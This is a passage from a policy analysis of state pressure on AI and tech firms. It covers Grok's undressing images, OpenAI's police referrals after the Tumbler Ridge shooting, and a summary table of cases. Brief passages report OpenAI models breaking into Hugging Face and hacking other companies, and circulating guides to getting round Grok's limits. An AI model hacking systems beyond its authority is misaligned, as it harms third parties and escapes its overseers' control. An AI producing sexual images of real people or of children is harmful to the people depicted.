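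Indonesia and Malaysia restored access within about three weeks, after X promised further safeguards. The formal investigations have been much slower. Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026) reports that prosecutors asked the judges to place Musk, former X chief executive Linda Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation. If those named ignored a summons, the judges could issue warrants that would have the same effect as placing them under formal investigation.

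In October, Ofcom entered the phase in which it will decide whether X broke the law. It had found that some users who had not verified their age could still see pornography, and X then changed its systems to block their access, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). This change is more clearly a result of the investigation than the January restrictions were, though it concerns age checks, not Grok's image tool. The Commission had not decided its Grok case by 3 December, ten months after opening it.

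### Whether the restrictions worked

A week after the second restriction, Conger and colleagues found that Grok's public account mostly ignored requests to put women in bikinis but still dressed them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Grok's separate app and website still let users make sexual images in private. X was also slow to remove old images. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, CCDH found that 29% of the sexualised images of children in its sample were still accessible on 15 January, and that others could be opened through a direct link after X had removed the post.

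Fontana and colleagues provide the most thorough test. From 19 February to 27 March 2026, they used ten accounts to collect about two million of Grok's public conversations on X at random times of day. Grok had made an image in 51,477 of these, and the images were still available in 50,041. The rest of the procedure had two steps:

1. An AI model looked at the text and pictures of each conversation, and flagged 2,643 in which a user seemed to have asked for a sexualised image of a real person and received one.
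2. A member of the team checked every flagged conversation by hand and confirmed 1,526.

That is 3.05% of the image conversations, or 2.94% excluding the 57 in which users said the picture was of themselves. The images appeared throughout the period, and on one day the share exceeded 6%. Nine users accounted for about a fifth of the cases, which suggests that banning repeat offenders would have helped.

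The 3% figure is not directly comparable with the 65% that CCDH found in early January, because the studies measured different things. CCDH counted any picture of a person in swimwear, while Fontana and colleagues counted only cases in which a user explicitly asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok complied. The fall is so large that much of it is probably real, but nobody has measured both periods in the same way, so the figures do not establish that the restrictions stopped nearly all the abuse.

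The types of request also suggest that the filter was too narrow. Only 5.2% of the confirmed cases specifically involved swapping someone's clothes for swimwear. In overlapping categories, 54.1% involved a sexualised outfit of any kind, from bunny suits and maid costumes to bikinis, and 42.2% involved removing clothes or showing more skin. This pattern would fit xAI having mainly blocked bikinis, the best-known request, but Fontana and colleagues have no earlier sample for comparison, so this explanation is a plausible guess. They recommend that safeguards consider the whole conversation, because a series of small edits can add up to an abusive image even if each one looks innocent.

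Their study covers only public posts, not what people made in the app, but other evidence suggests the problem continued there too. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026), citing a WIRED investigation, reports that dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American elected official were still available on Grok's website in June, and that guides to getting round the limits circulated openly. As it prepared to go public, Musk's SpaceX estimated the legal risks from Grok at more than €460 million.

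This may be partly because regulators had the most power over the public account. Ofcom is investigating X as a social network, and in February it had to explain the limits of Britain's Online Safety Act for AI chatbots. A company trying to satisfy such a regulator can restrict what appears on the network without restricting a private app.

The EU's Digital Services Act has a similar weakness in practice. It requires the largest platforms to assess the risks of their own services each year, but Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three reports had assessed Grok, although X had built it into the network. X had also rated the spread of child abuse images as a low risk. The EU has since banned AI tools for undressing people, effective early December 2026, but Vergnolle doubts that new rules will help more than enforcing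 the existing ones. Her argument is strong for X, where regulators already had jurisdiction, but weaker for standalone apps that the Act may not cover.

Whatever their faults, these restrictions count as a safety measure because they reduced a specific harm to identifiable people and did not limit anyone's political views.

### OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a secondary school. Ten days later the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 because of conversations about gun violence. Some employees had wanted to tell the police. The company decided not to because its threshold for a referral was a credible and imminent plan to cause serious physical harm, and it had not found one.

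Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, summoned OpenAI's safety staff to a meeting in Ottawa on 24 February. He said afterwards that he was disappointed they had brought no substantial new safety measures. Justice Minister Sean Fraser warned that if OpenAI did not make changes very quickly, the government would. This was close to the kind of threat Wu defends, because OpenAI could avoid a law by fixing a specific problem.

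OpenAI replied two days after the meeting with a letter saying it would now consider referring a user to the police even if the conversations did not reveal a target, method or time. It promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return, since the attacker had opened a second account. It also said it would have reported the original account under its new rules.

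The speed of the letter suggests that the summons affected at least when OpenAI announced its new rules and how specific it was. But the company said some of the changes were already under way, and public anger would have been hard to ignore even without a minister's involvement. Altman apologised to the town in April, and victims' families sued the company in the United States.

The new rules are a safety measure, but they rely on a company reading private conversations and deciding whom to report. People tell chatbots about violent thoughts, fiction they are writing and fears they would not share with a friend. OpenAI had defended its stricter threshold partly by arguing that unnecessary police visits can distress young people and their families and intrude on their privacy.

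The objection is strong because real attackers are so rare. Suppose OpenAI's reviewers look at 100,000 accounts with violent content in a year, and ten belong to people who will attack someone. If a looser rule sends 5% of the accounts to the police, that makes 5,000 referrals. Even if all ten attackers are among them, 99.8% of the referrals concern people who would never have hurt anyone. These numbers are invented, but any realistic ones would present the same problem. Some false alarms may be worth accepting to prevent a massacre. How many depends on what the police do with the referrals, because a quiet check of gun records does much less harm than sending armed officers to someone's door.

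OpenAI's arrangement also protects users less than Telegram's in one respect. Telegram waits for a court order about a particular suspect, whereas OpenAI contacts the police on its own judgement. If OpenAI makes similar referrals in countries that treat dissent as extremism, a rule written for school shootings could expose people who have only criticised their government. Canada's demand did not require such referrals, but other governments can now cite the precedent.

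### When Washington protects the company

Foreign governments have less leverage over an American company if the United States defends it. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced visa restrictions on foreign officials who, in the administration's view, censor Americans. That December the State Department barred five Europeans from the country, including Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had championed the DSA, and Imran Ahmed, the head of CCDH. Ahmed already lived in the United States and sued to avoid deportation. About a month later, CCDH published its count of Grok's images.

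A visa ban, like the arrest of a chief executive, puts pressure on a person rather than an institution. An official who enforces a platform law may be unable to visit family, speak at a conference or take a job in America. The US administration considers this a defence of free speech against foreigners who push American platforms to remove lawful posts. That concern is partly justified when a regulator pursues political opinions, but it hardly applies to fake nude pictures of children, which are also illegal in the United States.

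Trade threats put pressure on whole governments. In August 2025 Trump threatened new tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or rules he considered unfair to American technology companies. Canada had already dropped its tax on large digital companies that June, two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it. A government facing such threats has to decide whether regulating one platform is worth risking its car or steel exports.

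In September 2026 the US Justice Department also asked a court to let it support X's attempt to overturn a €120 million fine, which the Commission imposed in December 2025 partly for misleading blue checkmarks. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that this was the department's second intervention for a Musk company in three months. The Commission replied that it had a "sovereign right" to make laws that protect its citizens and was ready to defend the fine.

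It is harder to show that this support has changed how regulators treat AI companies. Vergnolle writes that Europeans face intense American pressure to scale back enforcement of the DSA, and the Commission's long delay over Grok is consistent with that. But the investigation that led to the checkmark fine also took two years, so the delay alone is weak evidence that the pressure worked. Ofcom and the Paris prosecutors have continued their cases. In July the Commission approved X's plan to comply with EU rules, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026), so X was still making some concessions to EU regulators.

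The clearest limit on a foreign government's leverage is that it usually cannot arrest an executive who stays abroad. French police could arrest Durov because he landed near Paris. Musk stayed away in April, and France can do little to him personally unless he travels to Europe or the United States extradites him. Extradition is very unlikely under an administration that defends his companies in court. An executive who expects that protection has less reason to fear a foreign summons.

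American protection is incomplete, however. On 23 November 2026 the Democratic attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued X, SpaceX and its AI subsidiary over the Grok images under their states' consumer protection laws. Because these suits are domestic, Musk cannot avoid them by staying in the United States, nor can the Trump administration dismiss them as foreign censorship.

France used formal leverage against Durov to get Telegram to cooperate with criminal investigations. Governments used both formal and informal leverage against xAI, from letters and public criticism to blocks and criminal inquiries, to stop Grok from undressing real people in images. Canada used informal leverage, a summons and a threat to legislate, to press OpenAI to report dangerous users.

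Telegram changed its policy a month after the arrest, and probably would not have cooperated so widely with Western police if the arrest had not happened. xAI restricted Grok on 8 and 14 January 2026, almost certainly sooner than it would have chosen to. OpenAI announced its new referral rules on 26 February, two days after the Ottawa meeting, but the public outcry alone might have led it to adopt similar rules.

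Telegram was still under investigation in July 2026, so its policy has not yet been tested without that pressure. The limits on Grok's public account stayed in place when Indonesia and Malaysia lifted their blocks early in the year, though users still got around them and other countries kept investigating. OpenAI has a reason to keep its referral rules even if Canadian ministers lose interest, because failing to make referrals can lead to costly lawsuits like those the families have brought.

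## What the cases share and where they differ

Companies' safety measures usually changed in the direction officials wanted, whatever kind of pressure they used. This table summarises the cases. The effect column covers only safety measures, so extra control of political content counts as no change.

| Case | Lever | What the state asked for | Company response | Effect on safety measures | How long it lasted |
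|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, 2020–23 | Formal: suspended share sale, lending rule, fines | Fund more of its own loans, accept supervision | Restructured | More (in finance, not AI) | Outlasted the crackdown |
| Chinese chatbots, since 2023 | Formal: approval before launch | Control political content, protect consumers | Complied | More for everyday harms, hardly any for severe ones | Pressure has never eased |
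| Z.ai, DeepSeek and MiniMax, 2026 | Informal: prospect of new rules | Nothing specific in public | Delayed or limited releases; DeepSeek wrote a risk policy | More, perhaps not because of the state | Too recent to judge |
| Manus and Chinese researchers, 2025–26 | Both: travel limits, order to undo a sale | Keep people and technology in China | Complied | None | Sale remains undone |
| Facebook, 2021 | Informal: emails, public criticism | Remove more false health claims | Tightened its rules | More, mixed with content control | Over by 2023 in the US |
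| Meta, 2024–25 | Informal: threats of prison and a review | Remove less | Loosened its rules | Fewer | Still in place in mid-2026 |
| Suppliers of AI to the US government, 2025 | Formal: purchasing terms | Politically neutral answers | Some published tests of bias | None known | Unknown |
| Intel, 2025, and Nvidia, 2026 | Informal: public demands | Remove one chief executive, reinstate another | Intel kept its chief executive and sold the state a stake; Nvidia reinstated Huang | None | Does not apply |
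| OpenAI's restructuring, 2024–25 | Formal: charity law | Nonprofit control, safety before profit | Made 20 written promises | More, mostly by protecting existing measures | In force a year later |
| Anthropic and its rivals at the Pentagon, 2025–26 | Both: contract terms, threats, designations | Allow every lawful use | Anthropic dropped most limits but kept two; rivals accepted | Fewer | Dispute continues |
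| Claude Fable 5, 2026 | Formal: export licence | Keep foreigners out while officials examined a bypass | Shut down two models, added a classifier | Slightly more | Controls ended after 18 days; classifier stayed |
| GPT-5.6, 2026 | Informal: request backed by a warning | Sell only to approved customers during testing | Held back the full release | Slightly more | Two weeks |
| White House commitments, 2023 | Informal: invitation, prospect of rules | Testing, security, openness | Published evidence for about half | Unclear | Testing agreements survived a change of president |
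| White House accord, 2026 | Informal: a lunch, later warnings | Police themselves | Accepted deadlines | Probably slightly more | Too recent to judge |
| Telegram, 2024 | Formal: founder's arrest | Help the police | Gave police more user data | None directly | Untested without pressure |
| Grok, 2026 | Both: blocks, inquiries, criticism | Stop undressing real people | Restricted image editing | More, with large gaps | Stayed after two blocks ended |
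| OpenAI in Canada, 2026 | Informal: summons, threat of a law | Report dangerous users | Lowered its threshold for telling the police | More, at a cost to privacy | Untested without pressure |

Ten of the 17 rows show more safety measures and two show fewer. That count makes the pressure look better for safety than it was, because several of the ten increases are small or doubtful, while Meta gave up a whole system of precautions.

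### Specific demands and demands for loyalty

What officials demanded is a better guide to the result than whether the pressure was formal or informal, which hardly helps to predict it. Informal pressure made Facebook stricter under one president and laxer under the next. No company in the table moved in the opposite direction from what officials wanted, although Anthropic refused part of the Pentagon's demand.

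Officials got quick results when they named one harm. OpenAI answered Canada's minister in two days, and X restricted Grok's image editing within two weeks of the first official complaints. A specific demand is easy to meet whatever its purpose, including when it weakens safeguards, as the Pentagon's "all lawful uses" clause did. That clause was as precise as any request for a safeguard. Companies also tended to fix only what officials had complained about. Anthropic's new classifier blocked the reported technique, and Grok's public account refused requests for bikinis but still produced images with leotards.

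Demands for loyalty produced no new safety measures. Trump's threats against Zuckerberg did not specify which rules Meta had to drop, so Zuckerberg could choose what to give up, and he chose rules he had never much liked. A vague threat leaves executives free to make the concession they mind least, which may well be dropping a safety measure that costs money and annoys users.

### Published terms, courts and outside checks

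Public terms that apply equally to every company make favouritism harder, but they do not guarantee safety. China publishes its filing rules and applies them to all public chatbots, yet the rules barely address severe risks. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July 2026 that the controls on Fable 5 had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, an unnamed senior official blamed the controls on Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to problems with the release. Other labs could learn little from this explanation, because nobody had published a standard for a responsible response.

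Court review protects companies from officials, but it does not consistently favour safety. Ant had no realistic way to sue, and its lending became safer. Anthropic sued and won back its civilian business but not its military contracts. In the appeals court's view, the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that the company might manipulate Claude's design (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). A less deferential court might have protected Anthropic better, but it might also delay a useful safety order in another case.

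Outside checks are more clearly connected to safety. Researchers found the gaps in Grok's restrictions because its posts were public, but critics could not see inside OpenAI and had to presume it was keeping eight of its 20 promises.

Testers also need some distance from the people applying the pressure. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that staff at the government's testing centre, formerly CAISI and now named for "Super Intelligence", were informally answering to a White House office after being asked to. There is no evidence that this changed a test result. But it gives labs and the public more reason to doubt the tests when the White House wants a model released or held back.

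Measures lasted when a binding rule or contract supported them, or when the company had its own reason to keep them. Ant's lending rule was binding, and the labs probably had their own reasons to keep their testing agreements with the government. Safety measures that depend on a president's mood are unlikely to last. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that on the day Trump signed the 2026 accord, he also promised that he would "never stifle the growth" of AI.

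### Studies from other industries

Economists have better data on pollution than anyone has on AI safety, because American factories have had to report their toxic releases since 1987. Two studies from 2000 used these reports and reached conclusions that seem to conflict.

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) explains why a company might cut pollution before any law requires it. People who want a law must pay to organise and lobby. Suppose a strict law would be worth 10 to them and the campaign would cost 4. Voluntary cuts worth just over 6 would then leave them no reason to campaign. If the campaign cost only 1, the industry would have to offer cuts worth just over 9. A stronger threat therefore brings more voluntary action, though still less than the law would have required. If the threat becomes strong enough, companies may stop making voluntary cuts and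 either fight the law or wait for it.

Maxwell and colleagues tested this idea on releases of 17 toxic chemicals in American states from 1987 to 1992. They measured the threat of regulation by the share of each state's population that belonged to two conservation groups. Because pollution might affect who joins such groups or where they live, they first predicted membership from other factors, such as education and voting. States with higher predicted membership had significantly lower releases per dollar of goods shipped.

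The study's main weakness is that conservationists are also customers, employees and neighbours. A factory surrounded by them may cut its pollution to keep their goodwill, even if it expects no new law. The study is therefore stronger evidence that outside pressure reduces pollution than that fear of regulation in particular does.

King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* examines what happens when an industry polices itself without penalties. American chemical companies lost public trust after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In 1989 their trade association created a programme called Responsible Care, which required members to adopt more than 100 management practices and report their own progress each year. It set no targets for cutting emissions, required no outside inspection and had never expelled a member for poor performance.

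The study followed about 1,500 firms and 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996, of which 130 firms were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. King and Lenox worked in four steps:

1. They weighted each chemical by how toxic it was, so that a pound of arsenic counted for much more than a pound of rubbing alcohol.
2. They estimated what a plant of a given size and type would normally release.
3. They scored each plant by how far it was above or below that figure, and averaged the scores for each firm.
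4. They compared how quickly members and non-members improved from one year to the next.

Dirtier firms were more likely to be members, and members improved more slowly than non-members. The difference in improvement lost statistical significance when the study compared each firm only with itself over time, though that test relied on the few firms that joined or left during the study. Members might also have reported their emissions more honestly. Even so, the data don't justify much confidence that membership helped, although the whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half.

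The two studies are compatible because they concern different kinds of pressure. Companies in the first faced a threat that grew if they did too little, whereas members of Responsible Care benefited from the programme's reputation whatever they did. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the American nuclear industry's self-policing body, which could pass its findings to a government regulator. It did so twice, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. The nuclear industry was also unusual in having few companies and little competition.

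The 2026 accord has more in common with Responsible Care, since it also requires no specific results and sets no penalties, although it does require an outside auditor. King and Lenox also warn that a shared programme can act as a "smoke screen" by making good and bad firms look alike. Anthropic and xAI both signed the accord, although they were near opposite ends of the Future of Life Institute's safety index.

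Governments may also settle for such agreements when they cannot pass anything stronger. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, suggests that some are weak tools used when political opposition rules out a tax. Trump opposed binding rules on AI, so the accord fits this explanation at least as well as it fits the theory that companies were trying to prevent a law.

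Research on AI firms has not met this standard. Even the study of the 2023 commitments had no comparison group, and it measured what companies published, not how safe their models were. AI has no equivalent of the toxic release reports, so nobody can repeat King and Lenox's method on AI labs until the labs have to report accidents and test results in a common form.

### Incidents, customers, investors and convictions

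Accidents are the most serious rival explanation. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Sam Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. No official is known to have asked for the pause. OpenAI also deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model involved, a more drastic step than most of those in the table.

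Incidents also make it harder to see what pressure achieves. A shooting, a flood of fake nudes or a newly found bypass alarms officials and the company at the same time. Officials would then demand a fix and the company would make one even if the demand had no effect. This problem affects the Grok, Canada and Fable 5 cases, which otherwise look like the best evidence that pressure works.

Customers and investors push labs both toward caution and away from it. Customers who depend on a model want it to be reliable, but some threatened to leave OpenAI when it shelved a model. Basu reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus described how the company could reach a valuation above $2 trillion and warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Altman said OpenAI would delay its own share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions", while the company was reportedly seeking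 at least $30 billion from private investors. The delay suggests he expected public shareholders to make caution harder.

Leaders' convictions best explain why companies responded differently to the same pressure. The Pentagon made the same demand of all its AI suppliers, and xAI accepted it while Anthropic refused. This explanation works less well for Meta, whose rules changed in opposite directions under the same chief executive.

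Employees' concerns do not always influence decisions. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the models began hacking other companies.

### What lab employees asked for in July 2026

In the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (28 July 2026), employees of the leading labs warned that AI companies might be close to automating their own research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. Because no company or country wanted to slow down alone, the employees asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for pacing development.

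More than 1,200 people had signed the statement by the next day, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). They included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The statement contained no request for any lab to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that many signatories he had spoken to wanted the option of a pause but not a pause itself.

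The signatories were a small minority of staff. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces estimates that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed. The staff totals came from LinkedIn and include people who do no research, so the shares among researchers are probably higher. Hardly anyone from xAI appeared on the list. In *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list from the first day, 267 of the 1,134 signatories, nearly a quarter, were anonymous, even though Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement.

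The statement is good evidence that some people at the labs want the state to act. It is weaker evidence of a staff revolt, because Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording. It also gives little support to the methods officials had been using that summer, because the signatories wanted a mechanism that would bind every lab and country, while the Commerce Department had been dealing with one company at a time.

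The AI Daily Brief lists the main criticisms, including regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules for their own benefit, and naivety about China. It also mentions the objection that the industry was asking Washington to stop work it could stop itself. That objection is only partly fair, because labs compete with each other and, as one OpenAI signatory noted, an agreement among competitors raises antitrust problems. But labs could at least start designing a mechanism. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote beside his signature that he would like them to do so before the government got involved.

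In September, state lawmakers made a similar request, calling on all frontier labs to negotiate a shared limit on their pace that third parties could verify (New York State Assembly, 2026). Later that month, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs made their own commitments, which experts assess in the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026). The lawmakers' request probably did not cause these commitments, since OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already concluded that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports.

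### The case for leverage

Supporters of state pressure can point to the competition that the employees described. Every lab might prefer that all of them test for another month, but each does best if only its rivals wait. Promises cannot easily fix this, because each lab still gains by breaking its own, but a government can make all of them wait. Pressure can also work faster than legislation, which may take years. A phone call from a cabinet secretary gave testers two more weeks with GPT-5.6.

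Critics reply that pressuring one lab does not solve a competition problem, since Anthropic's rivals could keep selling while Fable 5 was off the market. The gains were also small, and Rugaber and colleagues note that companies were already taking some of the steps in the accord or had promised to.

This reply is persuasive about the methods used in 2026, but it is really an argument for broader pressure, not for leaving labs alone.

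### The case against leverage

Opponents worry first that officials will use their powers arbitrarily. An official could use the same powers to delay a dangerous model or to demand a political favour or fewer limits on surveillance. Pressure can also silence the people who know most about the risks. Jack Ma stopped speaking publicly after the Ant suspension, and the Pentagon counted Anthropic's statements to the press as evidence against the company.

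Leverage may favour large incumbents too, since they have the contacts to negotiate. Zuckerberg drafted the accord that now applies to his company. In a study of voluntary pollution cuts, Innes and Sam (2008) list several selfish reasons for companies to volunteer, including getting fewer inspections and encouraging stricter standards that raise rivals' costs. A large lab can afford auditors and a team in Washington more easily than a small one can.

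The most worrying possibility is that labs will hide the flaws they find. Amazon's report of one bypass led to the shutdown of two models. Suppose a lab finds a similar flaw and thinks reporting it carries a 20% chance of a shutdown costing $500 million, for an expected cost of $100 million. If the lab has a 10% chance of being caught hiding the flaw, getting caught must cost it more than $1 billion for reporting to be the less expensive choice. These figures are invented, but California's SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, so lawsuits and lost trust would have to provide nearly all of the deterrent. Nobody has shown that a lab concealed a flaw for this reason.

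Supporters can answer that companies also hide problems when nobody is pressing them, because bad news puts off customers and investors. Rules can make this less likely by requiring reports, protecting employees who speak up, and punishing companies less for problems they report promptly than for problems they conceal. Those remedies depend on published rules, so this answer does little to defend secret letters and phone calls. Opponents are right that unpredictable punishment discourages disclosure, but voluntary disclosure was already poor, as supporters say.

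### The cases nobody hears about

Nearly all of these cases became public because someone sued, complained, leaked or boasted. Google's classified agreement with the Pentagon, for example, is known only through press reports. If a lab quietly adds a test or drops a filter after a phone call, there may be no record of it. Companies like to announce new safeguards but seldom announce removing them, so the table probably understates how often pressure reduces safety.

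Quiet refusals are missing too, which may make officials look more powerful than they are. If many companies ignore requests and hear nothing more, as Microsoft and Amazon apparently did when they stayed out of the accord, the well-known punishments are exceptions. Executives also lack information about quiet refusals, so one publicised punishment can frighten them more than the actual risk justifies.

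Many of the rows also involve the same actors. OpenAI appears in seven, and Trump or his administration appears in seven, including some of the same ones. Patterns that look like general rules about state pressure may therefore reflect one company's habits and one president's temperament.
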